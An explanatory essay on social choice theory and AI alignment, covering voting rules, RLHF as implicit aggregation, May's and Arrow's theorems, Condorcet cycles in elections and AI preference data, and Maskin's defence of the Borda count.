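# Social choice theorems and the conditions for workable group decisions about AI

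## How a group turns individual preferences into one decision

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences, votes or judgments into one collective result. It goes back to a dispute in eighteenth-century France between Jean-Charles de Borda and Nicolas de Condorcet over which candidate should win when voters rank several. The economist Kenneth Arrow gave the field its modern form in 1951. He wrote down conditions that any reasonable voting method should meet and proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more options meets all of them.

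Social choice theory is relevant to AI because many people have a stake in how AI systems behave, and they disagree. A company may write rules for its model to follow, or train it on people's opinions about which of two answers is better. A legislature or regulator may decide which systems anyone can build or use. In each case, a group with conflicting views ends up with one outcome, and somebody has to decide how those views determine it.

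### Options, profiles and rules

An option is one of the things the group may choose, such as a tax rate, a clause in a chatbot's rulebook or a draft answer to a question. With AI it can be hard to decide what the options are. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the options for a language model might be a handful of sampled answers to one prompt, or every possible answer to it. They might also be probability distributions over answers, since language models already respond with some randomness. On a controversial question, any single answer will leave out something that one side cares about, so varying the answer may be fairer than giving the same one every time.

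A preference ordering is one person's ranking of the options from best to worst, perhaps with ties. It has to be complete, meaning the person can compare any two options, and transitive, meaning someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The ordering is ordinal, so it records which option a person prefers but not by how much. A profile is the list of everyone's orderings. An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns every admissible profile into a group ranking or a group choice.

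Under the standard definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out, an aggregation rule is just a mapping from inputs to outputs, regardless of the steps that produce the outputs. So a training process that turns many people's opinions into one model can count as an aggregation rule, even if its designers never thought of it as a vote.

Even a tiny decision allows many possible rules. If three people each vote for one of two options, there are eight possible profiles, or combinations of votes. Each profile may lead to either option or to a tie, so there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible rules. Most of them are absurd, such as the rule that always picks the option the majority rejected. A few are dictatorships, in which one fixed person's vote settles everything. Theorists narrow these down by imposing conditions. Anonymity, for example, requires the result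 to stay the same when people swap ballots.

Some rules rank all the options, while others only pick a winner. A group with a ranking can take the top option as its choice, but a group with only a winner doesn't know the order of the rest. A legislature choosing between bills needs only a winner, while a developer who wants a score for every answer a model might give needs something closer to a full ranking. Other rules return a fixed number of winners, which suits a group that has to select ten principles from a list of a hundred.

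### Four ways of reading the same ballots

Suppose that 21 people must choose one of four draft rules, A, B, C and D, for how a chatbot handles medical questions. Their preferences follow a profile from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*:

| Number of people | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | A, C, B, D |
| 7 | B, D, C, A |
| 6 | C, B, D, A |

Under plurality rule, each person votes for one option and the option with the most votes wins. A gets 8 votes, B gets 7, C gets 6 and D gets none, so the group adopts A, even though 13 of the 21 people think A is the worst draft. The result doesn't reflect this because plurality rule counts only each person's first choice.

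The Borda count uses each voter's whole ranking. Each option gets one point for every option a voter ranks below it, so with four options a first place is worth 3 points, a second place 2, a third place 1 and a last place 0. B has 7 first places, 9 second places and 5 third places, which makes 21 + 18 + 5 = 44 points. C gets 38, A gets 24 and D gets 20, so the group adopts B.

Condorcet proposed comparing the options two at a time. A Condorcet winner beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. Here that is C, which beats A by 13 to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7. A, the plurality winner, loses all three of its contests.

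So B and C each have a serious claim to win. The Borda count gives weight to the size of each majority, and B does well because all 21 people prefer it to D, while only 14 prefer C to D. Under Condorcet's test, only the winner of each contest matters, so a majority of one is enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theorists still disagree about which of the two should win. One problem with the Borda count is that whoever draws up the list of drafts can change the result by including one that has no chance. B's victory depends on D being on the list, even though nobody ranks D first and everybody prefers B to it. If the group removes D and counts again, with 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, C gets 24 points and B gets 23.

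Approval voting asks for different information. Voters mark every option they find acceptable, and the option with the most marks wins. The rankings in the table do not settle the outcome, because they don't show where each person draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable:

- If everyone approves only their first choice, A wins with 8 marks.
- If everyone approves their top two, B wins with 16.
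- If the groups in the table approve, in order, their top one, two, three and one, C wins with 18.

All of these ballots are honest, in the sense that nobody approves an option while rejecting one they like better. Supporters and critics of approval voting disagree about whether its flexibility is a strength or a defect.

Different voting rules can produce different full rankings, as well as different winners, from the same ballots. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options in which the Borda count ranks the options C, B, A. Instant runoff, which repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first-place votes, reverses that ranking to A, B, C.

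### Where these choices arise in AI

Written rules are the easiest to recognise as a group decision. In constitutional AI, a method that researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles, and a language model uses them to revise draft answers and to judge which of two answers fits the principles better. Developers then train on those judgments. This reduces the need for human raters, but people still have to agree on the list. The researchers said they had chosen their first principles "in a fairly ad-hoc way", for research purposes. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, add that principles conflict, and that someone has to use discretion when they do.

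In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model using people's comparisons of answers. They start with a model that can already produce text and have it write two answers to the same prompt. A person picks the better one. Developers collect many such picks, from many people and on many prompts, and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a single score. This training makes the answers people preferred tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. Developers then train the original model to write answers that score well, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before. The reward model can also score answers that no person has seen, so a limited set of comparisons affects how the original model responds to new questions and new users.

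The score estimates a shared preference when raters mostly agree, but when they don't, it has to favor some raters' preferences over others'. If 60 percent of raters prefer a blunt answer to a question and 40 percent prefer a gentle one, the blunt answer gets the higher score, and the views of the 40 percent only narrow the gap between the two scores. If the last stage of training optimizes strongly for high scores, even a small gap can make the model blunt with nearly everyone. For this reason, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls the procedure an implicit social choice. Halpern and colleagues object mainly to how well the choice is hidden, because the usual method treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around one right answer, so nobody has to defend a way of resolving them.

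Voting theory is more familiar in public policy, where citizens or their representatives choose among laws, standards or permissions. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) argues that outside regulation leaves many collective decisions untouched because they come up during development. These include whether to build the system at all, what data to collect, how to label it when annotators disagree, which model architecture to use and what objective to train for. Few members of the public will have a view on architectures, but they may well have views on energy use or on whether a system can explain its decisions, and the architecture affects both. According to the paper, a small number of people currently make most of these choices.

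### What has to be settled before anyone votes

Before a group can count ballots, someone has to decide who votes and what goes on the ballots. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) divides the design of a group decision process into three choices: standing (who or what has its values counted), measurement (how to identify those values), and aggregation (how to combine them).

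Baum's examples show how much each choice can affect the result. A self-driving car that learns its driving style from its passengers gives standing to them but not to the people who live with its pollution. One study he cites found that a car's programming can change its energy use per mile by 13 percent. If one passenger is an environmentalist who likes to drive fast, the car will speed if it measures her values by watching her drive, but save energy if it uses a questionnaire. Either result could arguably be her true view. For aggregation, he points to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the Twitter users who talked to it. A vocal minority taught it obscenities by writing to it repeatedly. Tay might have turned out better if each person had had one vote.

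Baum argues that AI designers can't stay neutral by having a system learn its ethics from society, because society has no single aggregate view. It has many, and which one the system finds depends on the three choices. Designers also can't leave those choices to the process itself, because it needs some answer to all three before it can run, just as men were the ones who voted on whether to give women the vote.

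Baum seems right that somebody must first choose whose preferences count, how to measure them and how to combine them. But it doesn't follow that an AI company must make that choice, or that the choice has to last. A legislature could set the starting terms and include a procedure for changing them. Bachmann and colleagues similarly propose that a deliberative council, advised by experts, should decide how much weight each group's preferences get. Baum's point applies to the council too, since someone has to choose its members. A group can still make the first choice openly and leave it easy to revise.

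Even a well-designed process can give poor results if people vote under bad conditions. The political scientist Mahendra Prasad treats these conditions as a fourth matter for design. His *Rational group decision-making* (2019) separates methods for combining information from the conditions under which groups decide well. Interest in those conditions goes back to Condorcet, who wanted institutions that would make voters more honest, more knowledgeable and more independent in their thinking, as Prasad recounts in *Nicolas de Condorcet and the First Intelligence Explosion Hypothesis* (2019). In *Back to the Future* (2017), Prasad also calls for institutions that encourage altruism, since a capable group could otherwise use its knowledge for harm. No counting rule can supply these qualities. In the example of the 21 people, the Borda count gives B 44 points whether the seven who put B first thought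 the matter through separately or six of them copied the seventh.

### Preferences and judgments about facts

Condorcet cared about knowledge and independence because he often thought of a vote as a judgment that could be true or false. Jurors judge whether a defendant is guilty, and an expert panel might judge whether a technology is safe. In these cases each vote is evidence about a fact, and a good rule gets the fact right as often as possible. When people vote on where to go for dinner, they are expressing preferences, and there is no correct answer for the majority to find. A rule for combining preferences therefore needs a different justification, such as treating people equally or leaving few of them disappointed.

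People can use a ballot to express what they want or what they judge to be best, and an argument for voting can rest on either. Baum separates the argument that people should have a say in what affects them from the argument that crowds are wise. The argument from wisdom is circular unless it uses a standard of "better" that doesn't come from the crowd.

Training on comparisons mixes judgments of fact with matters of taste. One rater may reject an answer because it gives the wrong dose of a drug, and another because its tone is cold, but both rejections enter the data in the same form. As Conitzer and colleagues explain, the standard method assumes that there is one true reward function and that people's choices reflect it with some noise. That assumption is reasonable for the dose, but it treats a difference in taste about tone as a mistake by one of the raters.

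Moral questions are harder to classify as matters of fact or preference. On Prasad's reading, Condorcet thought moral claims have some probability of being true, just as claims about physics do. One person can verify them only weakly, but many people judging under good conditions might reach fair confidence. If so, a large vote on how an AI system should treat its users could be evidence about how it ought to treat them. Someone who thinks moral claims are neither true nor false has to treat the same vote as a record of preferences. On that view, the majority may be entitled to get its way, but its size isn't evidence that it is right.

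## Majority rule with two options and with three

When there are two options, two arguments support majority rule without assuming that the majority is right. One is that no other rule treats voters and options evenhandedly, and the other is that majority rule disappoints the fewest people. Theorems support both arguments, but both face problems when there is a third option.

### May's theorem

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May set out four conditions for a rule that chooses between two options, A and B. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version they are:

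- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of votes, however divided the group is.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same when people swap ballots.
- Neutrality: if every voter switches to the other option, the result switches too.
- Positive responsiveness: if an option is winning or tied, and some voters move to it while nobody moves away, that option wins.

May proved that majority rule meets all four conditions and that no other rule does. A group of three shows why. Three people choosing between A and B have 6,561 possible rules. Under anonymity, only the number of votes for A can matter. That number is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and each can lead to A, B or a tie, so 3⁴ = 81 rules remain. Under neutrality, the result when A has three votes fixes the result when it has none, and likewise for two votes and one, so 3² = 9 rules remain.

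Suppose that A has two votes out of three and still doesn't win. By neutrality, A must win or tie when it has only one vote. Positive responsiveness then requires A to win with two, which contradicts the supposition. So A wins with two votes, and therefore with three, which is majority rule. The same argument works for any odd number of voters. With an even number, anonymity and neutrality make an equal split a tie, and one extra vote breaks it.

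Any other rule gives up at least one of the conditions, sometimes for good reason. Giving some people more votes than others breaks anonymity. Requiring two thirds for a change breaks neutrality, because the status quo can win with little more than a third of the votes. Jury rules favor innocence in a similar way, and a regulator might want a rule that favors not licensing a dangerous technology. Requiring two thirds to adopt either option breaks positive responsiveness, because one extra vote no longer settles a tie.

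### The Rae–Taylor theorem

The second argument is a theorem named after the political scientists Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor. According to the theorem, majority rule maximizes each person's expected utility if each person gets a utility of 1 when the group's decision matches their vote and 0 when it doesn't, and is equally likely to prefer either option.

Suppose three people vote independently on a proposal, and each is equally likely to be for or against it. Under majority rule, a voter loses only if both of the others disagree with her, which has probability 1/4, so she agrees with the outcome with probability 3/4. If the proposal needs unanimity, she always gets the outcome she wants when she is against it, but when she is for it, she needs both of the others to be for it too. Her chance of agreeing with the outcome under unanimity is therefore 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 5/8.

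A dictator would do better than either, since he always agrees with the outcome. But the other two would agree with it only half the time, so the average for the three is 2/3. The theorem therefore makes sense as advice to people who can't count on a special position under the rule.

Majority rule sides with the larger camp in every profile, so no rule can satisfy more people in total, however likely each profile is. But how often each individual gets their way does depend on how likely the profiles are. If two of the three voters always vote together against the third, majority rule still satisfies as many people as possible each time, but the third voter never gets their way.

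The theorem also assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey showed in 2010 that when stakes differ, weighting each person's vote in proportion to their stake maximizes total utility. If two people would gain slightly from a looser privacy rule for a chatbot and a third would lose ten times as much as either gains, the third should outvote them. But somebody then has to judge how much each person stands to gain or lose, which ordinary ballots don't record.

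### Condorcet's paradox

Suppose a board of three must decide whether to publish a new AI model for anyone to download (A), offer it only through the developer's own service (B), or withhold it (C).

| Member | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Ines | A, B, C |
| Omar | B, C, A |
| Ruth | C, A, B |

Ruth would rather nobody had the model, but if it is coming out, she doesn't want one company to control it. All three rankings are reasonable and transitive. Yet Ines and Ruth prefer A to B, Ines and Omar prefer B to C, and Omar and Ruth prefer C to A, so whatever the board chooses, two of its three members would prefer another option. This is a majority cycle. Condorcet discovered that people with consistent preferences can produce one, a result known as Condorcet's paradox.

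With three voters and no ties, majority rule can produce the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A only if each voter rejects a different one of these three preferences and agrees with the other two. A voter with a transitive ranking can agree with at most two of the three, so three voters can give at most six agreements. The cycle requires all six, because each preference needs a majority of at least two.

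No voter accepts more than two of the three links in a three-option cycle, so the three majorities can't all be larger than two thirds. A board that required more than two thirds to rank one option above another would never produce such a cycle, though it would often fail to decide anything. Longer cycles are possible at higher thresholds. With ten options, each link can have the support of nine tenths of the voters.

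Cycles give power to whoever sets the order of voting. Many committees vote on two options and then put the winner against the next one. If the board votes this way, and its members vote honestly at each step, the outcome depends on where it starts:

- If A faces B first, A wins and then loses to C.
- If B faces C first, B wins and then loses to A.
- If C faces A first, C wins and then loses to B.

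The option that enters last wins every time. If Ines chairs the meeting, she can get A, her favorite, through two legitimate majority votes by starting with B against C. *Collective Choice Theory in Collaborative Computing* credits Duncan Black and Robin Farquharson with the classic accounts of how people can abuse committee procedures when there is a cycle. A chair has no such power when one option is a Condorcet winner, because that option wins every vote it is in.

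The arguments for majority rule with two options don't settle which rule a group should use with three. Theorists have proved results like May's for both pairwise majority voting and plurality rule, using different sets of conditions. Prasad argues for approval voting because he thinks majority rule should mean the majority's consent, not its preference. He imagines three friends ordering a pizza. Two prefer pepperoni to cheese but would accept either, and the third will eat only cheese. All three would consent to cheese, even though the majority prefers pepperoni.

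Approval voting can't produce a cycle, because voters mark the options they approve of instead of comparing them, and the options are ranked by number of approvals. But even with only two options, it gives the three friends the pizza that two of them like less. Someone who thinks majority preference is what counts therefore has reason to object before a third option is added.

Results can differ widely depending on whether voters are asked to name their top choice or to mark every candidate they would support. Prasad points to NBC News and Wall Street Journal polls of Republican voters in 2015 and 2016. From July 2015, Donald Trump led whenever voters named their top choice. When they marked every candidate they would support, he never came first, and in the last two polls before he secured the nomination he came last or tied for last.

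### How often cycles occur

Calculations of how often cycles occur usually start with an assumption called impartial culture, under which each voter is equally likely to have any possible ranking, independently of everyone else. Three options have six possible rankings, so three voters have 6³ = 216 possible profiles. A cycle like the board's needs one voter with each of three particular rankings, and there are six ways to assign them. Another six profiles produce the cycle in the opposite direction. The probability of a cycle is therefore 12/216, or about 5.6 percent.

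If voters are equally likely to hold any ranking of three options, the chance that there is no Condorcet winner rises to about 8.8 percent as the number of voters becomes very large. In a large electorate, A's margins over B and C are approximately normally distributed, with a correlation of 1/3. This is because A is first or last in two thirds of the rankings, which moves both margins the same way, and in the middle in one third, which moves them in opposite ways. The chance that both margins are positive is 1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/(2π), or about 0.304. Any of the three options could be the Condorcet winner, so the chance that there is one is 3 × 0.304 = 0.912, and otherwise there is a cycle. The chance that there is no Condorcet winner rises to about 17.5 percent with four options and about 25 percent with five.

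Real elections look very different. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) tested a new voting method and looked for Condorcet winners in four collections of ranked ballots.

| Ballots | Contests | Average number of options | No Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| US public elections (2004–2024) and American Psychological Association elections (1998–2021) | 538 | 5 | 2 (0.4%) |
| Scottish council elections, mostly 2012, 2017 and 2022 | 1,070 | 7 | 14 (1.3%) |
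| Australian mayoral and state elections (2015–2023) | 328 | 6 | 0 |
| Polls on a free online voting service | 22,309 | 9, in polls with a winner | 5,884 (26.4%) |

Excluding the online polls, 16 of 1,936 elections (less than 1 percent) lacked a Condorcet winner. Both American cases were cycles, and both were close. In a 2022 school board race in Oakland, California, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. If 24 of the voters who ranked Manigo above Hutchinson had reversed that order, Hutchinson would have beaten both rivals. In a 2021 Minneapolis city council race with about 10,000 voters, the smallest margin in the cycle was 15 votes, so eight voters could have broken it by doing the same.

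The figure for online polls is harder to interpret because these polls are small (those with a Condorcet winner had 33 ballots on average). Two options can easily tie in a small poll, which may leave no Condorcet winner even without a cycle. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) separates the two possibilities, using a collection that includes sports results as well as votes. In 86 percent of its cases one option beats all the others, and in another 8 percent some option is only unbeaten. In the remaining 6 percent every option loses to some other. Those cases must contain a cycle, because repeatedly moving from an option to one that beats it eventually leads back to an earlier option. The rate varies a lot with the kind of data. In rankings of cities, 37 percent of cases have an outright winner and 28 percent have only an unbeaten option, so 35 percent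 have a cycle at the top.

Real voters don't pick their rankings at random, and even a small departure from randomness can make cycles disappear. The 8.8 percent figure depends on an exact balance. Under impartial culture, every pair of options splits the population evenly, so chance decides all three contests however many people vote. Suppose instead that 20 percent of people have the ranking A, B, C and each of the other five rankings has 16 percent. Then 52 percent prefer A to B, 52 percent prefer B to C, and 52 percent prefer A to C. Among 10,000 voters drawn from this population, each of these majorities is about four standard deviations from a tie, so a cycle is almost impossible.

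A small tilt can also make a cycle almost certain in a large enough electorate. This would happen if the board members' three rankings had 18 percent each and the other three had about 15 percent each. So the mathematics alone doesn't make cycles rare. Their rarity in public elections is evidence that voters' rankings tend to follow a shared pattern, perhaps because many people place the candidates along the same left–right line.

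It is much less clear whether people's rankings of AI answers lean this way. An election has a few candidates and thousands of voters, while a language model can give an enormous number of answers to one prompt and only a few people may rate them. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, studied this situation with a random model in which some answers are more likely than others to rank high. They proved that with three or more raters, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. A single cycle prevents a reward model from matching every majority, because scores can't form a cycle.

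Condorcet winners also become rare in this model as the number of answers grows, provided the differences in quality stay within fixed limits. With three raters, quadrupling the number of answers roughly halves the chance of a Condorcet winner. This may matter less than it sounds, because when a cycle consists of many nearly equal answers, it makes little difference which one the AI gives. The results also depend on a random model, which would have predicted elections poorly.

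There are few measurements, and none covers quite the right thing. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) analyzes votes from the site in which GPT-4 beat every other selected model, making it the Condorcet winner. But these votes pool many different prompts, so they rank models and provide little evidence about how people would rank rival answers to a single question.

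Cycles can also appear when AI models do the judging. In *Close and Sort*, Liu, Chen and Yan (2026) built 3,600 profiles from a pool of 63 AI systems and ten AI judges. Each profile compared seven systems on five questions, and some profiles contained a majority cycle of three systems. Seven systems form 35 different trios, any of which can cycle, so a cycle is less surprising here than it would be with only three options. If a coin flip settled each of the 21 pairwise contests, more than 99 percent of profiles would contain a cycle. Because each profile rests on only five questions, chance probably accounts for some of the cycles found.

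Better data already exist. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) describes 2,710 groups of five people who each ranked four AI-written statements on a topic their group was discussing. The rankings come from experiments with the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts statements meant to win a divided group's support. Nasipuri and colleagues use the rankings to test a way of training reward models and don't report how many groups had a cycle. If the rankings were random, about 14 percent of the groups (some 376) would have no Condorcet winner. Comparing the actual number with that figure would show whether people's views of AI answers are as orderly as their views of candidates.

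## Arrow's theorem

Majority rule can produce a cycle with three options, which is a reason to look for a better way of combining rankings. Borda, Condorcet and later Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) each studied the properties of particular rules. Kenneth Arrow, then a graduate student, started instead from a set of conditions and asked which rules could meet them.

### The conditions

Arrow's question concerns a fixed list of options and a fixed, finite set of voters. The group must settle on a rule before it knows how anyone ranks the options. In the modern form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives, the conditions are:

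- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every profile of complete and transitive rankings, including rankings with ties.
- Social ordering: the result is always a complete and transitive ranking of the options, perhaps with ties.
- Unanimity: if every voter prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- Independence: the group's ranking of A and B depends only on how each voter ranks A against B. If every voter has the same order of A and B in two profiles, the group must have the same order of A and B in both.
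- No dictator: there is no voter whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever everyone else prefers.

Arrow's theorem is that with at least three options and finitely many voters, no rule meets all five conditions. With only two options, majority rule meets them all. Independence holds because there is no third option that could affect the result, and no cycle can form with fewer than three options.

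Independence is the least familiar condition. Suppose that five voters rank three options, and that two of them then change their minds about C:

| Number of voters | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| 2 | B, C, A | B, A, C |

Before the change, the Borda count gives B 7 points, A 6 and C 2, so B wins. Afterwards A has 8 points, B has 7 and C has none, so A wins. But no voter has changed their order of A and B, so the Borda count violates independence. Pairwise majority voting satisfies it, and here A beats B by 3 to 2 both times.

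The list of options is the same before and after, so this problem differs from changing a Borda result by adding a hopeless option to the ballot. Arrow seems to have confused the two conditions, though scholars still disagree about whether he did. He defended independence with the example of a candidate who dies after the vote, which changes the list of available options but not the voters' rankings.

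### Why the other conditions produce a dictator

The proof uses coalitions, which are any sets of voters, whether or not they act together. A coalition is decisive over A against B if the group ranks A above B whenever all the coalition's members do, whatever everyone else prefers. By unanimity, the coalition of all voters is decisive over every pair. The proof shows that some single voter must also be decisive over every pair. Miku (2022), in *The connection between Arrow theorem and Sperner lemma*, gives a short version with the same two steps as the proof below.

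The first step shows that power over one pair spreads to all pairs. Suppose a coalition gets its way on A against B in a profile where all its members prefer A and everyone else prefers B. By independence, it gets its way whenever voters split like this. Now take two more options, C and D, and any profile in which the members all prefer C to D. The others can have any view. Let the voters move A and B around, with nobody changing their order of C and D, until:

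- members of the coalition rank the four options C, A, B, D;
- everyone else has B at the top and A at the bottom, with C and D in between.

The group now ranks A above B, because the coalition is decisive over that pair. It also ranks C above A and B above D by unanimity, so it ranks C above D by transitivity. Since nobody changed their order of C and D, independence requires the group to rank C above D in the original profile too. The coalition is therefore decisive over C against D.

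With only three options, a shorter version of the argument extends the coalition's power from A against B to A against C and to C against B. Repeating these two steps extends it to every pair in both directions. A coalition that can win on one pair when everyone else opposes it is therefore decisive over all pairs.

The second step shows that any decisive coalition of two or more people contains a smaller one. The board that had to decide how to release an AI model serves as an example. Ines ranked the options A, B, C, Omar ranked them B, C, A, and Ruth ranked them C, A, B. Suppose that Ines and Omar together are decisive. They both prefer B to C, so the group ranks B above C. That leaves two possibilities for A:

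- If the group ranks A above C, Ines has won on that pair against both of the others. By the first step, she is decisive over every pair.
- If it doesn't, then C is at least level with A. Since B is above C, B is also above A. Only Omar prefers B to A, so he has won against both of the others and is decisive over every pair.

The same argument works for a decisive coalition of any size. If one part of the coalition has Ines's ranking, the other part has Omar's, and everyone outside it has Ruth's, then one of the two parts must be decisive. Repeating this step, starting with all the voters, produces smaller and smaller decisive coalitions. Because the number of voters is finite, the process ends with one person, who is a dictator.

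*Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) presents the second step differently, by proving that if two coalitions are decisive, the group of people in both is decisive too. Majority rule lacks this property, since Ines and Omar are a majority of the board, and so are Omar and Ruth, but Omar alone is not. With finitely many voters, the property implies that a single person is decisive. With infinitely many voters it need not, and the theorem no longer holds.

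### Giving up a condition

Arrow called his conditions value judgments, so a group can reject one of them without making a logical mistake. He defended unrestricted domain on the ground that the group doesn't know people's preferences in advance. Even with three voters and three options, there are 2,197 possible profiles, because each voter can rank the options in 13 ways, counting ties. But Arrow accepted that a group sometimes knows something about its members' preferences. If selfish people are dividing a pie, none will prefer a smaller slice, so the rule doesn't need to cover that preference. When members' preferences are sure to be similar enough, majority rule can meet all the other conditions. A developer who decides how to combine ratings before collecting any usually can't count on that similarity.

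In 1954 the economist James Buchanan objected to the demand for a transitive group ranking, arguing that Arrow had applied a property of individual choice to groups. Arrow later gave another reason for the demand. Transitivity stops the outcome from depending on the path the group takes to it, as the board's choice depended on which two options it compared first.

Relaxing transitivity slightly doesn't help much. Suppose a group ranks one option above another only when every voter does, and otherwise treats the two as tied. Strict preferences are still transitive under this rule, but ties are not. In the first profile of the five voters, for example, A is tied with both B and C, but B ranks above C. The rule meets Arrow's other conditions, but any single voter can stop the group from ranking one option above another.

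The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that if only the group's strict preferences have to be transitive, every rule that meets the other conditions creates an oligarchy. An oligarchy is a fixed set of voters who get their way whenever they agree, and each of them can veto any group preference that goes against their own. Piggins (2017), in *Sen's proofs of the Arrow and Gibbard theorems*, shows that Gibbard's result follows from the first step of the proof of Arrow's theorem, in which power spreads from one pair of options to another. Only the second step needs full transitivity. Conitzer and colleagues point out that a similar theorem covers rules that only pick a winner instead of ranking the options.

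Arrow thought that nobody could object to unanimity except on "a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want". The economist Amartya Sen did object, because unanimity can conflict with individual rights. But dropping unanimity only adds rules that are hardly ways of voting. One gives the same ranking whatever the voters prefer, and another reverses one fixed voter's ranking.

Almost nobody wants to drop the ban on dictators. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that the word "dictator" can mislead when some profiles are impossible. In its example, a committee of three votes by majority, and one member, Zelig, always adopts the preferences of whoever sits nearest. Zelig is always on the winning side, so he is a dictator by Arrow's definition, although he only follows other people. If every profile is possible, a dictator wins even when all the others disagree.

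### The dispute over independence

Most of the debate is about independence. The Borda count meets the other four conditions, and so do plurality rule and instant runoff, apart from some ties. According to Conitzer and colleagues, the general lesson of the research that followed Arrow is that groups should weaken independence if they work from rankings and want to avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes.

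Arrow later defended independence by arguing that a group can't observe what people think of unavailable options. The political scientist Gerry Mackie replied that the condition excludes much more than opinions of those options. In the 2000 US presidential election, whether the public preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush shouldn't depend on what voters thought of Abraham Lincoln, who wasn't a candidate. But independence also excludes their opinions of Ralph Nader, a candidate, which were as easy to observe as their opinions of Gore and Bush.

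Independence can also exclude information about fairness. The economist Marc Fleurbaey gives the example of Ann, who has ten apples and two oranges, and Bob, who has three apples and eleven oranges. One test of fairness is whether either would prefer the other's basket, which depends on how Ann and Bob rank the present division against a swap. But if the group is comparing the present division with some other transfer of fruit, the swap is a third option, so under independence the group must ignore how Ann and Bob rank it.

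Ian Little, another economist, made a more basic objection in 1952. He argued that when people's tastes change, there is no reason why the group's new ranking should match the old one in any particular way. This goes too far for a group that wants its rule to be predictable. Voters who learn that A beat B because two people changed their minds about C may reasonably ask why that mattered. But a good answer might be that the change gave evidence about how much those two people prefer B to A.

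Independence also has a practical defense, because rules that violate it can let voters gain by misreporting their preferences. In the Borda count, for example, a voter can help a favorite by ranking its main rival last.

### Maskin's weaker condition

The economist Eric Maskin (2024), in *Borda’s Rule and Arrow’s Independence Condition*, thinks the best argument for independence is that it prevents spoilers, candidates who change the result by splitting another candidate's vote. His example is based on the 2016 Republican primaries:

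| Share of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 40% | Trump, Kasich, Rubio |
| 35% | Kasich, Trump, Rubio |
| 25% | Rubio, Kasich, Trump |

Under plurality rule, Trump wins with 40 percent, although 60 percent of voters prefer Kasich to him. If Rubio's supporters moved Rubio from first place to last, Kasich would win with 60 percent. The winner would change from Trump to Kasich even though no voter had changed their order of the two, so plurality rule violates independence.

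Maskin argues that independence is stronger than it needs to be for this purpose, and that it stops a rule from responding to how strongly people prefer one option to another. In the example of the five voters, C isn't a spoiler, because nobody ranks it first. But its position hints at how strongly two of the voters prefer B to A. They first rank C between B and A, which suggests a strong preference, and later rank it below both, which suggests a weaker one.

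Suppose an observer knows that a voter values options A, B and C at 10, 6 and 0 in some order, but doesn't know the order. If the voter ranks C between A and B, the gap in value between A and B is 10. If she ranks C last, the gap is 4, and if she ranks it first, the gap is 6. Maskin proves that the expected gap is larger when the third option is in the middle, if the observer has no prior reason to treat any option differently from the others.

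His weaker condition therefore lets a rule use this clue. The group's ranking of A and B has to stay the same only if every voter keeps A and B in the same order, with the same number of options between them. This allows the Borda result to change in the five-voter example. It still rules out plurality, because Rubio's supporters never ranked him between Kasich and Trump. Maskin shows that it rules out instant runoff too.

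He then adds some conditions that nearly all familiar rules meet. Three of them extend May's conditions of anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness to more than two options. Ranking consistency requires that if several separate populations all arrive at the same ranking without ties, the option at the top of that ranking also comes top when they all vote together. Continuity requires that when the group ranks one option strictly above another, a small enough change in the ballots doesn't alter that. Maskin proves that only the Borda count meets all these conditions along with unrestricted domain and weaker independence.

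The board's three rankings show part of the reason. Suppose a large electorate is split equally among the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. If the group ranked A above B, neutrality and anonymity would also require it to rank B above C and C above A, because replacing A with B, B with C and C with A still leaves a third of the voters with each ranking. That would be a cycle, so the group has to treat all three options as tied.

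In these rankings, voters who prefer A to B always have the two next to each other, and voters who prefer B to A always have C in between. Under the weaker condition, if the share of voters with each ranking varies, the result between A and B can therefore depend only on the share who prefer A to B. A and B tie when that share is two thirds, so by positive responsiveness A beats B only when the share is higher. The Borda count gives the same result, since each voter with the ranking B, C, A puts B two points ahead, and each of the other voters puts A one point ahead. At first, three of the five voters preferred A to B, which is less than two thirds, so B won.

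Maskin's proof assumes a continuum of voters, which approximates a very large electorate. *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to finite groups by also requiring that the outcome not be too sensitive to a small change in voters' preferences.

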